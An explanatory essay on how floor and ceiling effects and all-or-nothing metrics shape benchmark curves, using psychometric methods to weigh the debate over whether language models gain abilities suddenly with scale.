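# Floor and ceiling effects in AI benchmarks and the debate over emergent abilities

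## What are floor and ceiling effects, and how do they bend a curve of progress?

An examiner learns very little about four-year-olds from an intelligence test written for adults. Nearly every question is too hard for them, so most get a score at or near the minimum, which is 40 on most IQ tests. Two children may both score 40 even if one knows twice as many words as the other. Psychologists call this a floor effect, in which scores bunch at the bottom of the range and hide differences among weak test-takers. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the range. If university students take a test written for ten-year-olds, their scores bunch near the maximum and don't show which of the strong students are stronger.

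Well-chosen tests can have this problem too. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work with 217 children who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. The children took a standard IQ test for their age, and 94% of the boys got the lowest possible score on the arithmetic section.

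A ceiling is a property of the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, distinguish it from an asymptote, which is the most a person can achieve however long they practise. They make a similar distinction for zeros. In a survey of drinking, many people report zero because they do not drink, so zero is their true value and not a substitute for a lower number that the survey could not record. A zero on a test does not by itself show whether the taker lacks the skill altogether or has a little of it that the test misses.

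AI researchers run into the same difficulty. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule, called the metric, for turning a model's outputs into a score. A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Scale is the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data or computation. A model family is a set of models built in the same way at different scales. When researchers plot one family's benchmark scores against scale, the line sometimes stays flat and then rises sharply. The claim that language models gain some abilities suddenly comes from such plots. Psychologists have long known how steady improvement can produce a line of that shape.

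### The S-shaped curve

Their main tool here is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates takers' ability and items' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. (An item is a single question.) Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Paul Lazarsfeld developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. Major American test publishers now rely on it, as Lawrence Rudner writes in the foreword to Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001). In the simplest version, the probability p that a taker answers an item correctly is

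p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, the test taker has an even chance. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Raising ability relative to difficulty in equal steps, from a gap of −3 to 3, gives the following results.

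| Ability minus difficulty | Probability correct | Gain over the previous step | Probability correct with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | | 29% |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points | 34% |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 91% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 96% |

Suppose a pupil's ability starts at −6 and rises by one unit every month. After three months the pupil scores only 5%, and five months later, 88%. Ability rises at a constant rate, but the score curve is flat, then steep, then flat again.

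The bend looks sharper when the items are similar in difficulty. The table describes a test on which every item is equally hard. If the items were spread evenly in difficulty from −3 to 3, the average score would climb by 10 to 13 points at each step, which is close to a straight line. The same pupil's score will therefore rise more suddenly on a test with equally hard items than on one with varied items.

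The curve shows that a jump in scores is compatible with steady growth in ability, but it cannot show that the growth really was steady, because equal steps of ability are equal only by the model's definition. We could stretch the ability scale in some places and squeeze it in others, adjust the curve to match, and fit the same answers equally well.

### Guessing, and too few items

On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing can still expect to score at the chance level by guessing, which is 25% with four options. Item response theory accounts for this by adding a parameter c, the probability of a lucky guess, which changes the formula to c + (1 − c)p. The last column of the table uses c = 0.25. Guessing raises the floor and compresses the scores above it, so the first step up adds 5 points instead of 7. In practice, test designers estimate c from the data, because even weak test-takers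 can often rule out a silly option.

One cause of a floor is the range of the score, which cannot go below zero or, on average, below chance level. Another is the sample of items, because the number of items limits a test's resolution, the smallest difference in score it can register. On a test of 100 items, nobody can score half a percent. Someone with some ability can also score zero. A person whose true success rate is 3% will miss all 100 items about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Zero correct out of 100 is therefore compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 1,000 items, that bound drops to about 0.3%.

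The earlier example of the pupil shows how the two causes combine. At −6, −5 and −4, the true success rates are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.8%. On a 100-item test without guessing, the pupil's chances of scoring zero are 78%, 51% and 16%, so three months of real progress could appear as a row of zeros. A much longer test would fix the small sample and show the differences between the months, but the range would still be squeezed, so the line would still look flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

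Guessing makes the problem of small samples worse. A pure guesser on 100 four-option items scores 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A test taker at −3 has an expected score of 29, which a pure guesser could easily reach by luck.

Item response theory quantifies these effects. In the simple model without guessing, an item gives p(1 − p) units of information about a taker's ability, where p is the taker's chance of answering correctly. That is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 99%, about 25 times less. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With a hundred items, the standard error is about 0.2 units if the taker has a 50% chance on each, but about one unit, a whole row of the table, if the chance is 99%. The same is true at 1% if guessing is impossible. If a taker can guess among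 four options, an item three units too hard gives only about an eighth of the information it would give without guessing.

The random error in a score shrinks near the floor and ceiling. On 100 items, it is about 5 percentage points at a score of 50% and only 1 point at 99%. Readers may mistake the small error bars near the ceiling for good measurement, even though uncertainty about ability is largest there.

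### Detection and repair

Researchers usually check for floor and ceiling effects by counting how many respondents get the lowest or highest possible score. Those who follow the criteria that Terwee and colleagues (2007) set out in *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* flag an effect when 15% or more of respondents get either score. *The General Hopelessness Scale*, which introduces a questionnaire with possible scores from 21 to 147, reports a clear pass, with one respondent (0.3%) at the minimum and nobody above 129. A total score can also pass while one of its parts fails badly. *Validity and reliability of the pediatric quality of life inventory™ 4.0*, a study of children with burns and similar injuries, found that between 28% and 55% of respondents had the top score on the questions about social life, depending on the form, but no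 more than 10.3% had the top total score.

The 15% cutoff is a convention. Terwee and colleagues drew their criteria from existing guidelines and consensus within their own group, and later simulations show no sign of a threshold below which the harm stops. In *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, Zhu and Gonzalez (2017) generated artificial data with a known effect and moved a growing share of the scores to a floor. With 5% of scores at the floor, an ordinary analysis underestimated the effect by 5%. With 15% the shortfall was about 15%, and with 25% it was 26%.

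A ceiling can make steady growth look curved. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 people who took a test five times and improved, on average, in a straight line. They then lowered every score above 13 to 13, which put about 43% of people at the ceiling on the last occasion and fewer than 1% on the first. Without the ceiling, a standard statistical test correctly selected a straight line over a curve in 95.4% of 500 runs. With the ceiling, it never did. The ceiling also shrank the average gain from 5.0 points to 4.2 and made it falsely appear that people who started higher improved less. Even a milder ceiling, with 18% of people at the top on the last occasion, cut the rate of correct selections to 34%.

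Wang and colleagues tried two obvious fixes: deleting everyone who reached the ceiling, which removes the best performers, and treating the top scores as missing. Both left the estimates biased. A Tobit model recovered the straight line and the full gain of 5.0 points in the simulations. The economist James Tobin introduced this model in 1958 for censored data, in which values past some limit appear only as the limit. Under the model, each person has a true score that may lie beyond the limit. Scores below the ceiling are used as they stand, while a score at the ceiling is taken to mean only that the true score is at least that high.

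A ceiling can also change which group appears to learn faster. Wang and colleagues analysed 608 adults who heard the same list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each hearing. By the fourth trial, 44% of those under 40 recalled all 12 words, against 16% of those aged 60 and over. In an ordinary analysis, the young adults appeared to learn the slowest, gaining 3.6 words against 3.8 for the oldest group. The Tobit model estimated the largest gain for the young adults, at 4.3 words against 4.0 for the oldest. These estimates no longer suggest that young adults learn more slowly, but the gap is not much larger than its margin of error, so it would be rash to conclude that they learn faster.

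Zhu and Gonzalez report a similar case at the floor. They reanalysed a trial of a shared-reading programme for 252 preschool children in Texas, most of whom spoke Spanish at home and scored very low on English vocabulary tests. On one of the two tests, the programme's effect was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for the floor. This case is weaker than it first appears, because the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. It became significant because the standard error was slightly smaller.

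Tobit models rely on an assumption about the unobserved scores. The usual version assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, as they did in both simulations. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates can be wrong if the real distribution has another shape.

Measuring the missing range is safer. A test designer can add easier or harder items so that every taker meets some questions they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, which give the most information. Sometimes the data already contain the lost differences, because the scoring rule created the floor. Sansone and colleagues point out that IQ tests convert raw points into a standard score, and that the conversion stops at a minimum. In their example, a ten-year-old with 10 raw points, where the average for the age is about 24, is more than four standard deviations below the average, but the official table stops at three.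 When they used the raw points to compute each child's actual distance from the average, they found differences between children with identical official scores. In the earlier fragile X work, scores recomputed this way tracked the children's everyday living skills better than the official ones did, so the recovered differences were not just noise.

### Comparing growth between groups

Bounded scores are especially misleading when used to compare how fast two groups improve. If two classes each gain one unit of ability, the one that moves from −3 to −2 raises its score by 7 points, while the one that moves from −1 to 0 raises its score by 23 and appears to have made about three times as much progress. The bend can also hide a difference. A class that moves from 1 to 3 gains 22 points, about the same as the class that moved from −1 to 0, though it progressed twice as far.

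Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument with an imaginary memory experiment. People recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in the second. This larger drop does not establish that forgetting is faster in the second condition. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the quality of a memory to the probability of recall, all consistent with the data. Forgetting was faster in the second condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower in the second under the last. A researcher who knows only that the curve rises can safely interpret only a crossover, in which the condition that was ahead falls behind. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because such a curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top. A researcher who knows the exact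 curve can convert the scores and compare the conditions on the underlying quantity, but in memory research the curve was seldom known.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with a car journey. Over 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14. The same increase in speed saves different amounts of time, even though no floor or ceiling is involved. Wagenmakers and colleagues see floor and ceiling effects as only the most visible case of a deeper problem, which is that a measure need not change in proportion to the thing of interest. They also looked at how often psychologists cited Loftus, what statistics textbooks taught and how researchers answered a questionnaire, and found that most experimental psychologists did not know of the problem 33 years after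 his paper.

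## How did Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explain sudden jumps by the choice of metric?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to a certain size and then rises well above chance. They listed dozens of examples, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian.

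Addition is a much-cited example of a sudden jump. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described the results of GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Leading models can now add much longer numbers. The jump was puzzling because cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the correct next token, falls so steadily with scale that researchers can forecast it with a simple formula. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single task to the daily weather, which is harder to predict.

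Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They focused on two features of emergent abilities, their sharp appearance and the unpredictable scale at which they appear. They set out to show that a model family can seem to have both features even when it improves steadily.

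Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact string match, which gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, might make gradual improvement look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model picks one option instead of writing a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula with testable predictions and extended the argument to classification.

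### From smooth loss to a sudden jump

The derivation begins with the loss. Suppose that for a model with N parameters

loss = (N/c)^a

where c is a positive constant and a is negative. Each doubling of N then multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and the argument only needs a loss that falls smoothly. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

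p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^a)

and it approaches 1 as the model grows. Now let a task require L correct tokens, such as an addition problem whose answer has L digits, with one token per digit. If errors on different tokens are independent, the average score under exact string match is about p^L.

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that must be changed, added or removed to turn the output into the target. If the output has the right length, the average distance is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

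| Chance that each token is correct | Exact string match | Average token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. The exact-match score rises by 3 points in the first case and 42 in the second. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves a general version of this result for answers with several fields, showing that exact match on an item can flip from 0 to 1 while confidence in each field rises smoothly.

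Researchers usually plot scores against model size on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Under the power law above, requiring more tokens shifts the curve on such a plot to the right without changing its shape or making it steeper. Since p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^a), the five-token curve is the one-token curve with a larger c. With a = −0.5, the shift is a factor of 25 in model size. The long flat part at the start of the curve, which for a single token may lie at model sizes too small for anyone to test, can then fall inside the range that researchers plot.

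The same reasoning can be used to estimate per-digit accuracy from the addition scores. If a three-digit answer needs three correct tokens, per-digit accuracy is the cube root of the score, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93%. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the score rises tenfold while per-digit accuracy roughly doubles. A power law with exponent a ≈ −0.93 fits the 8% and 80% scores and gives about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the reported "less than 1%". This is a weak test, because a curve with two adjustable constants can always pass through two points, and the remaining figure is only an upper limit.

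Using cube roots of the scores to estimate accuracy per digit depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. When a model adds numbers, a mistake in carrying a digit can spoil the next one. The second is that each digit is one token. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports that numbers of seven to nine digits take three tokens in those models. If a whole three-digit answer is one token, there is no reason to take a cube root. Many sums of three-digit numbers also have four digits, for which a cube root is the wrong root.

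Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, since there is no long string to get right. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option receives the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If four models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55, their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, are 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The average grade on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same scale, much as a test has a steeper curve when its items are equally hard. The argument therefore explains how a jump on a classification task could arise, but only under this condition, which exact string match on long answers does not require.

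### Which causes are floor effects?

Schaeffer and colleagues name three causes of an apparent jump: a metric that distorts the per-token error rate, too few test items to measure the small models' performance, and too few large models. They write mainly about the first two.

A test with too few items can produce a floor effect in the strict sense, because a model that occasionally succeeds may still score zero. The original GPT-3 tests were long enough to avoid most of this problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task. Even a model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 would solve about five of them if the answers had five tokens. A lack of items therefore can't be the main reason the small GPT-3 models looked so weak at addition.

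Exact string match creates a floor effect by squeezing the scores of weak models together near zero, but it also bends the curve higher up, where scores don't bunch. Loftus and Wagenmakers described this broader problem in psychology, in which a measure does not change in proportion to what researchers want to measure.

Having too few large models leaves a gap along the horizontal axis, which is a different problem from a floor effect. In March 2023, OpenAI's service let outsiders query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two largest differ by a factor of 26, so even a gradual improvement between them would have looked like a sudden jump.

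### The tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested those four models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the answers by exact string match, accuracy jumped with scale for answers of four or five digits. They then changed only the metric, counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs, and the scores improved gradually with scale.

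They also kept exact string match and generated more test problems. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance. With each extra digit in the answer, exact-match accuracy shrank by a similar factor and edit distance grew by a similar amount, roughly as the formula predicts.

For other model families they had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed, and it often applies several metrics to one task. If emergence belonged to a task and a model family, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, it should appear under every reasonable metric. To look for it, they used an emergence score that BIG-Bench's own authors had introduced under the name "breakthroughness", as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes. With the models in order of size,

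emergence score = ± (best score − worst score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring models)

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does. A model family whose scores rise in equal steps gets a value one less than its number of models. The value is much higher for a family whose scores stay flat across many model sizes and then jump.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. A high emergence score only suggests emergence, because a small rise can score highly if the other steps are even smaller, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a hand-picked list of emergent abilities. On that list, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The list came from Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined emergent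 abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues did not choose cases to favour their own argument. The 92% share would be weaker evidence that the choice of metric explains the jumps if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway.

BIG-Bench is also so large that some jumps could appear by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 90,000 combinations (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put the number at about a million). Anyone who searches these for striking curves will find the jumps first.

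Schaeffer and colleagues could run a more direct check on LaMDA, a Google model family, because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple choice grade metric, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score.

In their last set of experiments, they created jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of abrupt transitions in vision models, so they trained small networks on images. One set of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, it rose sharply at a certain network size. Networks that classified handwritten characters gave a similar result when a score of 1 required several correct answers in a row. These experiments prove that a metric can make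 smooth improvement look like a jump, but they can't prove that the jumps in language models arose this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities", and that their message concerns some previously claimed ones. They also allow that some jumps could be genuine and others produced by the metric. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from their own university, goes much further. In it, Schaeffer calls the metrics behind apparent jumps "very harsh judges", which fits the evidence, but the article also concludes that nobody need worry about creating artificial general intelligence by accident. The paper's evidence can't support that conclusion, because it comes from two arithmetic tasks, some published scores and a few vision networks.

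The paper's practical advice has lasted better. It recommends continuous metrics for forecasting, or a great deal of test data if the metric is all-or-nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the metric as the first thing to check in any claim of emergence, and adds other checks, such as varying the prompts and looking inside the model for progress that precedes the visible jump.

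### Objections to the evidence

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find the metric-based explanation less robust than it looks. They object to using token edit distance to measure arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

The example is fair, but exact string match ignores the size of an error too. Schaeffer and colleagues could also reply that they needed the metric only to find out whether the models' outputs changed abruptly, and a count of wrong tokens is reasonable for that. But users may care about a different measure. Someone who needs correct sums has no use for four right digits out of five, so for that person the rise from 8% to 80% is real. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

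The plot of the retest with more problems has a weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues showed accuracy on a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. They deny that anything has "evaporated", the word Schaeffer and colleagues used in their caption.

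They are right that the steep rise is still there, but the formula predicts one. If the per-token rate goes from 0.6 to 0.98, exact string match on five tokens goes from 8% to 90%. The logarithmic axis also shows that the small models were above chance and improving, which a linear axis would hide. So the retest is evidence against the idea that small models lack the ability altogether, but it doesn't make the rise any less steep. It is harder to judge from four models whether anyone could have predicted the rise. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the supposedly smooth edit-distance curves, and they note that the match with the formula is only qualitative, without error bounds or a statistical test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's paper doesn't adequately address these criticisms.

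Berti and colleagues also mention tasks that jump under metrics with partial credit, including French-to-English translation under BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. An appendix to the 2023 paper offers an explanation for BLEU. The metric multiplies the match rates for sequences of different lengths, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. In the appendix's example, a three-word output identical to the reference scores 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still be harsh on weak models. This explanation is specific to BLEU and doesn't account for the other tasks Berti and colleagues list, such as one about the periodic table.

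Berti and colleagues write that the 2023 analysis counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, which they find too strict. Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5. Four models in equal steps would get 3. A cutoff of 100 would therefore miss many curves that look emergent, and could make emergence seem confined to fewer metrics than it is. The published paper does not state a cutoff in its text, and its figure of 92% comes from Wei's list, which does not depend on one. The objection weakens the count of 5 metrics out of 39 much more than the finding about exact string match and multiple choice grade.

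The LaMDA result is the most open to criticism. By Berti and colleagues' count, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only three tasks, and on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, LaMDA's score had not jumped even under the original metric. A jump therefore disappeared on only two tasks. In fairness, several other model families were private, so nobody outside the companies could rescore their outputs. Two tasks are enough to show that a change of metric can remove a jump on a classification task, which Wei and colleagues had doubted, but too few to show how often it would do so across the dozens of abilities on the original list.

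## Do the jumps disappear when the measurement is improved?

Some do, but "jump" can mean several things. A score may rise sharply even under a continuous metric, which registers small improvements. It may be impossible to forecast from smaller models, whether or not it rises sharply. An all-or-nothing score may also matter in itself, because people need fully correct answers. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others.

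In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defended all-or-nothing scoring. Anyone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei thought any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues had largely granted that exact answers matter, and the example doesn't show whether the ability itself appears suddenly.

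On a task that asks models to write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, Wei found that the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink, or abrupt change in slope. He also argued that smooth substitute metrics matter a great deal if they help forecast the score people care about. In the 2022 data, loss improved among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, but no one had been able to use that improvement to forecast when accuracy would rise.

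### A kink in the curve

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens in a huge body of text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets at regular points during training. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

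One of the four was MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions on subjects from history to law. Accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss reached 2.2 and then climbed gradually. A shortage of questions can't explain the flat stretch, because the standard error of a pure guesser's score on a test that long is only about 0.4 points. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain it either, because the average probability of the correct option also stayed flat and then rose. The result is good evidence of a kink but not of a sudden jump. The kink came at about the same loss in all three models, so it was not specific to one model size. The 2.2 figure is specific to the models' training text and how it was divided into tokens.

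The Brier score, by contrast, began to fall before the loss reached 2.2. A fall normally means improvement, but Du and colleagues deny that this early one was progress. Their version of the score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values (100% for the right option and 0% for the others) across all four options. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A small model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident. The average probability of the correct option doesn't have this fault, because it is 25% for both models.

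The objection weakens the 2023 LaMDA result, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues, who count four rescored tasks rather than three, estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than blind guessing. Their estimate depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. The smooth curves show that the small models were changing, since becoming less overconfident is a real change, but they don't show that those models were learning the answers.

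Sharp changes can also appear in the loss. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds remained when they measured loss instead of right and wrong answers.

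### Luck in training

Researchers usually train only one model at each size. A model's performance depends partly on its random seed, a number that determines its starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each scale, varying only the seed. In one experiment, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

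At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that failed and one that succeeded. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The share of networks that scored above 20% and the average score of those networks both rose mostly gradually.

Suppose the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over hundreds of runs would rise in a nearly straight line. A researcher who trains one model per size might see two failures followed by three successes, and would report a jump between the second size and the third. With other seeds, the jump would come somewhere else.

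The networks still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a metric that changes continuously, the highest loss on any single token in the answer, as well as exact string match, so the metric did not create the clusters. The clusters also appeared suddenly. With one layer, no network could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful networks first appeared at three layers. The researchers interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a plot with one run per size can put the threshold in the wrong place.

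They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Because training a large model from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, they took models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset some of the final layers to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%, well below chance, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. The larger models all did so at just 10%. The smaller models' loss at 10% also formed two clusters, a statistically significant result (p < 0.001).

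*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* is the clearest evidence that a continuous metric won't always smooth out a jump. It is also evidence against an ability appearing at one fixed model size. But the addition networks were tiny, and much of the Qwen result concerns whether a model learned to reply with a valid option at all. It is unknown whether the largest models vary this much from run to run.

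### Averages over questions and models

An average score can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. Among small models, the two trends roughly cancelled, which kept the overall score flat. It started to climb at about the scale where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise.

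One of the hard questions is which way heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% of a blind guess. They gave 29% to an option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has begun to learn the subject but doesn't yet handle the negation can therefore do worse than blind guessing.

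Wu and Lo also criticise the ordinary Brier score because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Their version uses only the probability of the correct option, but overconfidence can still distort it. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for one that always gives each option 25%. Some of the decline on hard questions could therefore come from growing confidence rather than worse knowledge. Under this continuous metric, scores on MMLU and an arithmetic task still rose sharply past a certain scale, while those on a Persian question-answering task rose smoothly.

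According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed far more models, with 1,186 on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The curves were continuous and often wavy, and they levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

Sun and Wang fitted smooth curves to many models with different designs and training data, so their analysis is poor evidence about jumps within one model family. If each family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would still rise gradually, just as the average over many seeds does. The analysis does show that models do not all start to succeed on these benchmarks at the same size.

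### Forecasting the score

A steep rise counts as emergence under the 2022 definition only if it was also unpredictable. Small models often score zero, which makes prediction harder because there is no trend to extend.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) addresses this with PassUntil, a method that varies the number of answers a model gives. The model answers a question until r of its answers are correct, and the tester estimates its success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Suppose three models of increasing size have success rates of 0.002%, 0.02% and 0.2%. In a hundred attempts each, all three would probably score zero. With PassUntil and r = 1, their first correct answers would come after about 50,000, 5,000 and 500 attempts on average, making the steady improvement visible.

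In practice, r is only 1 or 2 to save computation, so the estimate for a single question is rough. The method also needs a quick way to check every answer. It can't remove the floor on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon produces the correct option.

Small models that score above the floor can still be a poor guide to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as loss fell. Scores jumped on some of the other 28, but on others they got worse, changed direction, were very noisy or showed no trend, so emergence is only one of the ways in which scores can be unpredictable.

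Results also depend on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another benchmark, scores seemed to show no trend because the models tested had losses that were too similar. The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and could differ under other setups.

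Poorly tuned small models may be partly responsible for irregular scaling. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as how fast a model learns. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could find no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they could accurately predict the loss of larger models. Trying more combinations helps predict loss more than benchmark scores, and they still maintain that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it.

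Several recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the computation used in training. With accuracy Q rescaled so that chance is 0, their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

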